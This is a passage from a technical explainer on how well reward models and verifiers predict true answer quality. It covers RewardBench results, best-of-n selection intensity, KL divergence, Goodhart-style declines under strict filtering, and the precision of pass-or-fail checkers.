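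Newer reward models do much better on harder tests. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, a reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The best reward model in the 2025 ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognizing on-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another category uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and penalizes reward models whose scores differ more among the correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones.

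The formula above can't convert these percentages to ρ, because each question has four answers, chosen to include clear errors. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers. For the factual questions, some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. For the on-topic questions, the wrong answers were responses to a slightly altered prompt. Neither procedure reproduces the differences among sixteen ordinary samples from one model.

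Malik and colleagues did check the benchmark against such samples. They drew 16 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average test results of the answers they picked. This is good evidence that the benchmark helps developers choose a reward model for best-of-n. But the correlation is across reward models, so it doesn't give the ρ of any one of them or the share of a score gain that is real. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, checks its ranking against best-of-16 in the same way.

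The benchmark was less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good results. Some top-scoring reward models gave poor results because they and the model being trained came from different base models.

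### Does accuracy predict the gain?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to a larger real gain in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Human preferences were not available for every answer, so they used reward models as gold scorers. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same roughly 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served as the gold scorer for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

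They measured each reward model's accuracy against the gold scorer on the original RewardBench, then used the model to pick the best of 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts and, separately, to guide PPO training. For each use, they divided the rise in gold score by the rise from using the gold scorer itself in the same way. For best-of-n, this ratio is the share of the achievable gain. Under the normal model, it should equal ρ.

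Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different outcomes. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance in outcomes unexplained, even though all ten reward models had the same architecture and differed only in their labels. Wen and colleagues also tested public reward models, using best-of-32 with GPT-4o as the judge, and again found a positive relationship with exceptions.

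They then changed the test set to see what would improve the prediction:

- **Source of the answers.** Using only answers from the model that would later write the candidates didn't help consistently. The rank correlation with the outcome fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.
- **Type of prompt.** For best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the outcome on coding prompts, but only 0.24 with the outcome on mathematics.
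- **Answers per prompt.** Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. With the total number of answers fixed, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.
- **Calibration.** Calibration error predicted almost nothing, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This fits the earlier point that calibration doesn't change which answers a filter keeps.

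Ranking ten reward models is easier than estimating ρ for one of them. A test made of easy pairs can put the ten in the right order while overstating the accuracy of each. The result for the source of the answers is therefore compatible with the case for measuring ρ on one model's samples.

Wen and colleagues also derived how accuracy should relate to gold gain if a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent normal noise. They wrote accuracy as an integral, which they solved numerically and which equals the arcsine formula above. In their derivation, the gold gain is ρ² times the reward model's own score gain, so at 75% accuracy half of a score gain should be real.

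In the best-of-n data, some combinations had ratios far from what this curve predicts for their accuracy. Stricter selection hardly ever lowered the gold score when the gold scorer was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but when it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score eventually fell under nearly all the other reward models. Independent normal noise can't explain that fall, since it can only make true quality rise less than the score. Wen and colleagues suspect other forms of Goodhart's law are involved. The setup is also limited because its ten reward models share a base model and most of their labels, so they probably agree with one another more than any of them agrees with people.

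Two 2026 studies of reinforcement learning found weaker links between a reward model's accuracy and the gain from training with it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true gain, as measured by another reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They usually got better predictions by ignoring ranking errors among answers that scored below the language model's average, since training makes those answers less likely anyway. As noted earlier, such errors hardly matter to a strict filter either. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 for reward models that write out their reasoning. On one of its three benchmarks, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from.

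These results apply less directly to a single round of filtering, because reinforcement learning can move a model toward answers it would rarely have written at the start.

### How far annotators agree

No test can show that a scorer is more accurate than the test's own labels. In Norman and colleagues' results, for example, all 21 judges agreed with between 79% and 85% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The same judges scored between 65% and 96% on JudgeBench, where each pair has one objectively correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-4o by about two points on MT-Bench (85% to 83%) but by 29 points on JudgeBench (96% to 67%). The top MT-Bench scores are close to the 85% limit calculated above for annotators who disagree on a quarter of pairs. Noise in the votes may therefore hide real differences between strong judges, though the two tests also measure different abilities.

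Agreement between annotators varies greatly with the task. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people used detailed rules to label 1,000 responses to requests that tested research integrity, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated legal analyses from 1 to 5. Their agreement beyond chance on comprehensiveness was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

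The legal study then compared three language model judges with the average of the annotators' ratings and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33. It attributes this to the judges following a pattern of their own rather than human judgment. But noise in the annotators' ratings could account for a good part of the low correlations. If one annotator's rating has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.48 with that average. Relative to that limit, the judges did considerably better than the raw figures suggest. The annotators all ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order, so their average ratings of each setting were more dependable than their ratings of single answers, which are what a filter needs.

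For open-ended tasks, a developer may need many ratings per answer to tell whether ρ is 0.6 or 0.8. Some disagreement between raters reflects different tastes, which more ratings will not remove. In that case, true quality has to mean something like the average preference of a chosen group of users.

### Repeatability and validity

Many studies of judges use "reliability" to mean repeatability, which is how well a scorer agrees with itself when it scores the same answers again. ρ measures validity, which is how well the scorer agrees with true quality. A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, so the reliability figures from these studies cannot be used in place of ρ².

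The difference is easy to see if we split the error into a part s that stays the same on every run and a part t that changes. If both are independent of quality,

repeatability = (σ_q² + σ_s²) / σ_r², while ρ² = σ_q² / σ_r²

Repeatability is therefore an upper limit on ρ², so a scorer with low repeatability must be poor. High repeatability doesn't prove that a scorer is good, because an ordinary reward model always computes the same score for the same text and so has a repeatability of 1 however bad its scores are. Averaging several runs of the same judge reduces t but leaves s unchanged. Averaging different scorers can also reduce s if they don't share the same errors.

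Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be repeatable without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges they tested, at 0.992, but was right on only 65% of JudgeBench pairs. When they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. Other judges were both repeatable and accurate. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeatability of 0.98 and was right on 96% of JudgeBench pairs.

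Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. In the legal study, the three judges agreed with one another much more than the annotators did (0.41 compared with 0.09). The judges may have agreed because they were right or because they made the same mistakes, and their agreement alone can't show which.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of judges by editing the answers. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only surface features such as length or format changed, but only 0.319 for responding when the substance changed. Human labels have a related problem, since simple models that read only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A reward model could therefore reach 67% accuracy on these votes, and an apparent ρ of 0.52, without assessing the content.

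Scoring the same answer twice also can't separate one-off errors from systematic ones, because both recur on every run. A reward model that overrates an answer because of an accidental choice of words may score a close paraphrase correctly, but if it overrates the answer for being long, it will overrate the paraphrase too. A developer therefore has to score altered versions of the answer to tell the two kinds of error apart.

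## What does stricter selection buy, and when does it lower quality?

If scoring errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, stricter selection raises true quality and leaves the share of the score gain that comes from noise unchanged. The returns shrink quickly. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers per prompt adds about as much quality as going from one to four. In several experiments with real reward models, quality stopped rising or fell as selection became stricter, while the score kept climbing.

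### Selection intensity

For best-of-n, the selection intensity i is, as before, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For a filter that keeps the top fraction p of a large pool, it is

i = φ(z)/p

where z is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. Keeping the top 10% puts the cutoff at 1.28. The curve's height there is 0.1755, so the intensity is 1.755.

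The last two columns of the table use the earlier example, with ρ = 0.7 and quality measured in standard deviations.

| n | Intensity of best-of-n | Intensity of keeping the top 1/n | Score gain | Realized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.52 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 3.35 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 4.63 | 2.27 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 4.37 | 6.10 | 2.99 |

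Keeping the top 1/n of a pool retains as many answers as best-of-n. If scores are comparable across prompts, its selection intensity is slightly higher because it doesn't have to keep one answer from every prompt.

Intensity grows roughly like √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the expected maximum never exceeds this bound and approaches it as n becomes large, though slowly. At n = 1,000, the bound is 3.72 and the expected maximum is 3.24. Doubling the intensity of best-of-16 would take nearly 3,000 answers per prompt. With a fixed pool, moving the cutoff from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the intensity by about half but leaves a tenth as many training examples.

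In this model, S = iσ_r and R = ρ²S, so a stricter filter multiplies both gains by the same factor. Noise makes up 51% of the score gain in every row of the table, but the amount of noise grows from 0.75 at n = 4 to 2.36 at n = 1,000. A developer who treats the score gain as a quality gain therefore overestimates quality by more when the filter is stricter.

### How far selection moves the answers

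Researchers often measure strictness by KL divergence instead of n, because it also applies to training methods that have no n. For a filter, the KL divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised an answer's probability, averaged over the selected answers. If a filter keeps the top fraction p, every kept answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/p).

For best-of-n, the winner's rank u has density nu^(n−1), while an ordinary answer's rank is uniform. The KL divergence is the winner's average value of log(nu^(n−1)), which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

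KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16, 3.17 for best-of-64 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000. In an explanation of the method, OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper limit on the KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. For best-of-16 and answers that each have a probability below one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula can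 be far off for multiple-choice questions or other very short answers.

KL divergence also limits how much any method can raise the mean score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the gain is at most σ_r√(2KL) if the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For n between 4 and 1,000, the best-of-n gains in the table are 91% to 94% of this limit. A different selection rule with the same scores and the same KL divergence could therefore raise the mean score only slightly more.

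### Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on strictness. Human ratings of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scorer. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. From n answers written by a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, each smaller reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the gold scorer rated the picks.

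One large set of answers per prompt is enough to measure the effect of selecting the best of n answers for any smaller n. Once the reward model has ranked the set, we can calculate by counting the probability that each answer would rank highest among n drawn at random, then use those probabilities to find the expected gold score of the selected answer.

As n grew, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the small reward model's own score continued to rise. With d = √KL, the gold gain followed the curve

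gold gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. That makes it much stronger evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

They interpret the two constants as measures of two different failures. Selection on noise alone would make the gold gain a straight line in d, less steep than the line for the reward model's own score, and the shortfall in α measures this effect. The term βd² bends the line down, and they attribute most of the bend to answers unlike those the reward model trained on, where its scores no longer predict quality.

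The breeder's equation supports the interpretation of α. Selection intensity is almost exactly proportional to d, with i/d equal to 1.29 at n = 4 and 1.35 at n = 60,000. Since R = iρσ_q, independent normal noise would produce a nearly straight line with a slope of about 1.3ρσ_q and can't explain the bend. The interpretation of β is less certain, because several other kinds of error could also bend the curve. Gao and colleagues point out that α is ambiguous too. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may reward length itself. Selecting for length would then bring no improvement, which would look like noise on their curves.

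The curve also implies that the noise share rises with strictness. At the peak, where d = α/(2β), the real gain is exactly half of what the straight line would give. If the reward model's own score grows in proportion to d, the real share of the score gain also halves by that point. For example, if half of a filter's score gain is real at low n, only a quarter would be real at its best n. This estimate of the share is approximate because the reward models' own scores rose a little less than proportionally.

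Missing the best n by a moderate amount costs little. If the peak is at n = 64, for example, the formula gives these fractions of the peak gain:

| n | Fraction of the peak gold gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 70% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% |

The gain would return to zero only at about 900,000 answers per prompt. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in n, so a developer who is unsure where the gain peaks loses little by choosing a smaller n.

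Larger reward models did better, and both constants changed smoothly with size. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit found for one method doesn't apply to the other.

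The results behind these averages vary a lot between prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked the correct answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher reward model score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, which the gold scorer mistakenly rated above the sponge, at 0.55.

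### How much strictness the training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

Stricter selection helps when K is small. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the reward model has too little information for stricter selection to help further.

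Their argument starts from a simplified world. Every possible answer has its own independent, normally distributed quality, with standard deviation σ_q. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer knows only the results of M comparisons. The gain in quality then cannot exceed

σ_q √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K uses a general inequality. Choose any positive number t. Moving the answer distribution by K nats can raise the average of t(q − μ) to at most K plus the logarithm of the original average of e^(t(q−μ)). For normal quality, that logarithm is t²σ_q²/2. Dividing by t gives

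gain ≤ K/t + tσ_q²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ_q, where it equals σ_q√(2K).

The limit from M follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside this set gives average quality in expectation. Even a perfect analysis of the comparisons can therefore at most find the best of about 2pM answers. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ_q√(2 log(2pM)).

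Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence K should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is a stand-in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1 for large n, so n can grow in proportion to M. However, their proof that a gain of this order is achievable uses √M in place of M. Under these two results, 100 times as many comparisons would justify 10 to 100 times as many answers per prompt. Neither result gives a specific n, because developers can't measure p directly.

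To test the rule, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold scorer and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain that each reward model reached at any n.

They fitted this peak gain with a constant plus a multiple of √log M. Without label noise, the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They then drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, and the fit still explained about 95% to 96%. A straight line in M fitted far worse, explaining 57% of the variation for the smallest reward model without noise.

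The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better with noisy labels. The two larger reward models favored the square root when labels had no noise. Each fit used ten points and a free constant, so it tested the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain the theory predicts. The theory also assumes that comparisons involving one answer reveal nothing about another, whereas the experiment used only new prompts for evaluation, so every gain depended on the reward model generalizing from other prompts.

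The result does show that the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 40%, and another tenfold increase would raise it by a further 9%.

It also shows a limit of the normal-error formula, in which the gain keeps growing with n for any fixed ρ. A reward model trained on limited data can't keep the same ρ at ever more extreme ranks, because it eventually lacks the information to distinguish the best answers from the merely good ones. On its own, this makes quality level off. In the theory, selecting too strictly is wasteful but doesn't lower quality, since the reward model gives a calibrated prediction of quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires errors that favor worse answers.

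### When quality can fall

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that how quality changes as selection gets stricter depends on how the scorer's errors relate to the answers that selection favors. Quality therefore doesn't have to rise and then fall just because the scorer is imperfect.

Gui and colleagues give an exact condition for when stricter selection lowers quality, based on the curve of average answer quality against score rank. If this curve never falls, increasing n in best-of-n never lowers expected quality. If it rises to a single peak and then falls, expected quality also has at most one peak as n increases. Selection can smooth out a dip in the curve but can't create one. The average quality of the highest-scoring answers therefore determines whether a strict filter is harmful, and several kinds of error can lower it.

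### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Heavy-tailed scoring errors are usually modest but occasionally very large.

Suppose quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution and an answer's score, the sum of the two, is 8. An even split, with 4 from quality and 4 from error, is about nine million times as likely as average quality with an error of 8, so an extreme score still indicates high quality. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, average quality with an error of 8 is about 240 times as likely as the even split, and the extreme score mostly indicates a large error.

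Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results for a filter that keeps every answer scoring above a cutoff. If the reward model's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept answers returns to the original mean as the cutoff rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain disappears, not that quality ends up below that of unfiltered answers.

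They also prove that a KL budget does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Making rare, extremely overrated answers slightly more common can raise the mean score arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays close to zero and quality does not improve.

When quality has a maximum, as a test score does, it can also level off below that maximum. Gui and colleagues show that this happens when errors have exponential tails, while normal errors let quality approach the maximum. Heavy-tailed errors eventually return it to the mean. In their simulations, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom all produced a decline by n = 512. A higher correlation between score and quality delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

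The evidence suggests that reward models don't usually have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, but it would be unusual for heavy-tailed errors to produce them.

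If so, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably dependent, with high scores activating features that users dislike. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### Answers that the scorer judges erratically

Normally distributed errors can also cause problems if they are larger for some answers than for others, because the answers with noisier scores are then overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

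Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. For 90% of the answers, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. For the other 10%, perhaps long technical answers, it is 3. The errors average zero in both groups, and the groups are equally good. Over all answers, ρ is 0.69, almost the same as in the earlier example, so the simple formula gives a noise share of 53% at any strictness, but the actual results differ.

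| Share of answers kept | Kept answers from the erratic group | Score gain | Realized gain | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 1.90 | 1.11 | 42% |
| 6% | 44% | 3.10 | 1.26 | 59% |
| 2% | 84% | 4.48 | 0.82 | 82% |
| 1% | 99% | 5.49 | 0.59 | 89% |

Keeping the top 1% of answers instead of the top 6% raises the gain in reward model score by more than three quarters but cuts the realized gain in quality by more than half. At the strictest setting, nearly all the kept answers come from the group that the reward model scores least accurately. Removing that group before filtering and keeping the top 2% of the rest would give a realized gain of 2.17.

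Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, prove that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. In their construction, most of the n options have no error, but on the order of log n very noisy ones are enough that picking the highest score gives little more than average quality. A good rule would still come close to the best option. Subtracting a fixed multiple of each option's error size from its score doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

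In the table, both groups are equally good, so selecting the erratic group makes the filter less useful but doesn't make the answers worse than average. If the erratic answers are also worse, strict selection can lower quality. When Gui and colleagues simulated this case, one scorer that failed still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good pairwise accuracy does not rule out this failure.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which reducing errors makes selection worse. Quality is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for every answer, so stricter selection raises quality without limit. Removing the error from all answers more than one standard deviation from average quality makes the scorer perfect on the best answers, but strict selection then yields only average quality. Very high scores now come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, because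 excellent answers no longer have errors that could raise their scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers have a higher mean score, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c. With few samples, the difference in means dominates and selection helps. With many, the wider spread of the wrong answers gives them the highest scores. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for correct and wrong answers gives the approximate crossover:

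n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, n* is only 7. Small differences in spread change n* a lot, so it is hard to predict from rough estimates. n* is the point where the wrong answers catch up with the correct ones, which is not exactly the n with the best accuracy.

Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy fell at large n. These findings make unequal error variance a more plausible explanation for real declines than heavy tails, at least for problems with checkable answers.

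### Features that stop indicating quality

Some features, such as answer length in the earlier example from Gao and colleagues, indicate quality only within the usual range. If a reward model rewards length without limit, a mild filter may improve quality by selecting medium-length answers over short ones, while a strict filter selects the longest answers available and can lower quality.

This error is systematic, so more comparisons of ordinary answers won't necessarily correct it. The new comparisons would have to include the long answers that the strict filter selects. Larger reward models may still help. Gao and colleagues found that β fell as reward models grew, which they interpreted as greater robustness on unfamiliar answers.

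Gui and colleagues varied only the reward model's input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a Tulu 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters picked one answer from n of them. When the reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no reliable decline by n = 256. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points.

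The unfamiliar format probably contributed to the decline, because hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no reliable decline. When a newer Skywork reward model selected from the same answers, results kept improving up to n = 256, even without the question. How strictly a developer can filter therefore depends on the reward model and the details of its input, as well as on the answers.

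### How often real filters become too strict

Declines seem to be uncommon at moderate strictness. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing Python programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others made the results worse from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

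Checking the top-ranked answers predicted where a smaller n would help, but ordinary pairwise accuracy on the same candidates predicted it almost as well. The spread of the highest scores was not a useful warning sign. A developer can't tell from scores alone when stricter selection lowers quality, and has to measure the quality of some top-scoring answers.

The low failure rate at n = 32 is compatible with the more frequent problems that Yano and colleagues found, since they sampled up to 10,000 answers and unequal errors matter more at large n. It is also weak evidence that much stricter filters would rarely fail, because those filters pick from the extreme top of the ranking far more often.

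## Does the same rule hold for pass-or-fail filters?

A pass-or-fail filter raises the share of correct answers from its starting level to the filter's precision, the fraction of accepted answers that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how hard the problem is. With the same filter, two thirds of accepted answers can be correct on one problem and fewer than one in ten on another. In the most detailed training experiment so far, the trained model's gain was nearly proportional to precision. Rejecting correct answers barely reduced the gain, as long as enough correct answers remained for each problem.

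### Precision and the realized gain

Let p be the share of a model's answers to a problem that are correct. The filter accepts a share t of the correct answers (the true positive rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). In total it accepts

P(accept) = pt + (1 − p)f

and its precision is

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0, mean quality rises from p to the precision. Subtracting p gives the realized gain:

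R = p(1 − p)(t − f) / P(accept)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, since p(1 − p)(t − f) is the covariance between acceptance and correctness.

Suppose t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. If p = 0.3, the filter accepts 270 correct answers and 140 wrong ones out of 1,000. About 66% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 36 percentage points. On a harder problem with p = 0.02, it accepts 18 correct answers and 196 wrong ones. Only about 8% are correct, a gain of 6 points.

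The ratio t/f determines how much a filter helps, because the odds that an accepted answer is correct are t/f times the odds before filtering. In the example, t/f is 4.5. The table applies the formula to error rates from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Checker | t | f | Precision at p = 0.3 | Precision at p = 0.02 |
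|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.90 | 0.20 | 66% | 8% |
| Language model judge on MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 52% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B reward model with a cutoff | 0.61 | 0.02 | 93% | 38% |
| Answer-matching rules on MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

The AceMath reward model rejects almost 40% of correct answers, but it is far more precise than the filter in the example because it accepts so few wrong ones. The rates come from different sets of answers, so they are more useful for illustrating the formula than for ranking the checkers.

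If a pass counts as a score of 1 and a fail as 0, the score gain is S = 1 − P(accept). With only two possible scores, average quality is always a linear function of score, so the rule R = bS holds exactly. In the two worked cases, b is 0.61 and 0.08, so noise makes up 39% and 92% of the score gain. The reliability of a pass-or-fail filter, ρ² = b(t − f), is lower than b in both cases, at 0.43 and 0.06. The filter can overrate only wrong answers and underrate only correct ones, so its errors depend on quality, and R = ρ²S underestimates the realized gain.

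### Hard problems and extra samples

Sampling more answers to a problem doesn't change the filter's precision on that problem. But it adds hard problems to the training data that would otherwise have had no accepted answer, and most of the accepted answers to those problems are wrong.

Suppose half the problems have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.02, and the developer keeps one accepted answer for each problem that has any. With one draw per problem, 41% of the easier problems and 21% of the harder ones enter the training set, and 46% of the kept answers are correct. With 16 draws, nearly every problem enters, which more than triples the size of the training set, but only 37% of the kept answers are correct.

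Rao, Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). They assume that the filter accepts every correct answer, that f is the same for all problems, and that every value of p is equally likely beforehand. The more attempts a problem takes to produce its first accepted answer, the more likely that answer is to be a false pass. As the number of attempts grows, this probability approaches 100%.

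The prediction was tested on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. Three mathematics PhDs reviewed 300 accepted answers. They found false passes in 28% of the answers to problems where the first pass came within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. These figures include correct final answers with unsound reasoning, so the share of wrong final answers was probably much lower. Two language models used as judges found fewer false passes but the same upward trend.

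In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". The model matched the false reference in 28.1% of cases with 16 attempts per problem and in 4.3% with two. But after four rounds of training on the corrupted data, accuracy was lower with two attempts (12.7%) than with 16 (19.1%), which Rao and colleagues attribute to a shortage of usable training examples. Their method also trains on rejected answers, so these accuracies may not apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

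### Measuring precision before filtering

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) predict how much a checker will help by subtracting the model's original accuracy from the checker's precision. This "verifier gain" is the same quantity as R above. They calculated it for 37 language models on nine sets of problems, with models checking both their own answers and those of other models.

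To test the prediction, they paired 12 models as solvers and checkers in all 144 combinations. Each solver made up to ten attempts, stopping when the checker accepted an answer. The prediction matched the measured gains more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected for a formula that assumes unlimited attempts. But the prediction is probably too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. In the mixed example above, a single round of checking gives a precision of 46%, while retrying until every problem has an accepted answer gives 37%.

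Models gained most from a checker in a different model family and least from checking their own answers. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers were more similar to their own. Checking their own answers added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 answers and 73% of DeepSeek answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

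Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. All these results come from selecting among answers when the model is used, so they don't measure what a model would learn from training on the accepted answers.

### What precision is worth after training

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They first trained Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems with hidden tests. The resulting model solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first try. It then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems.

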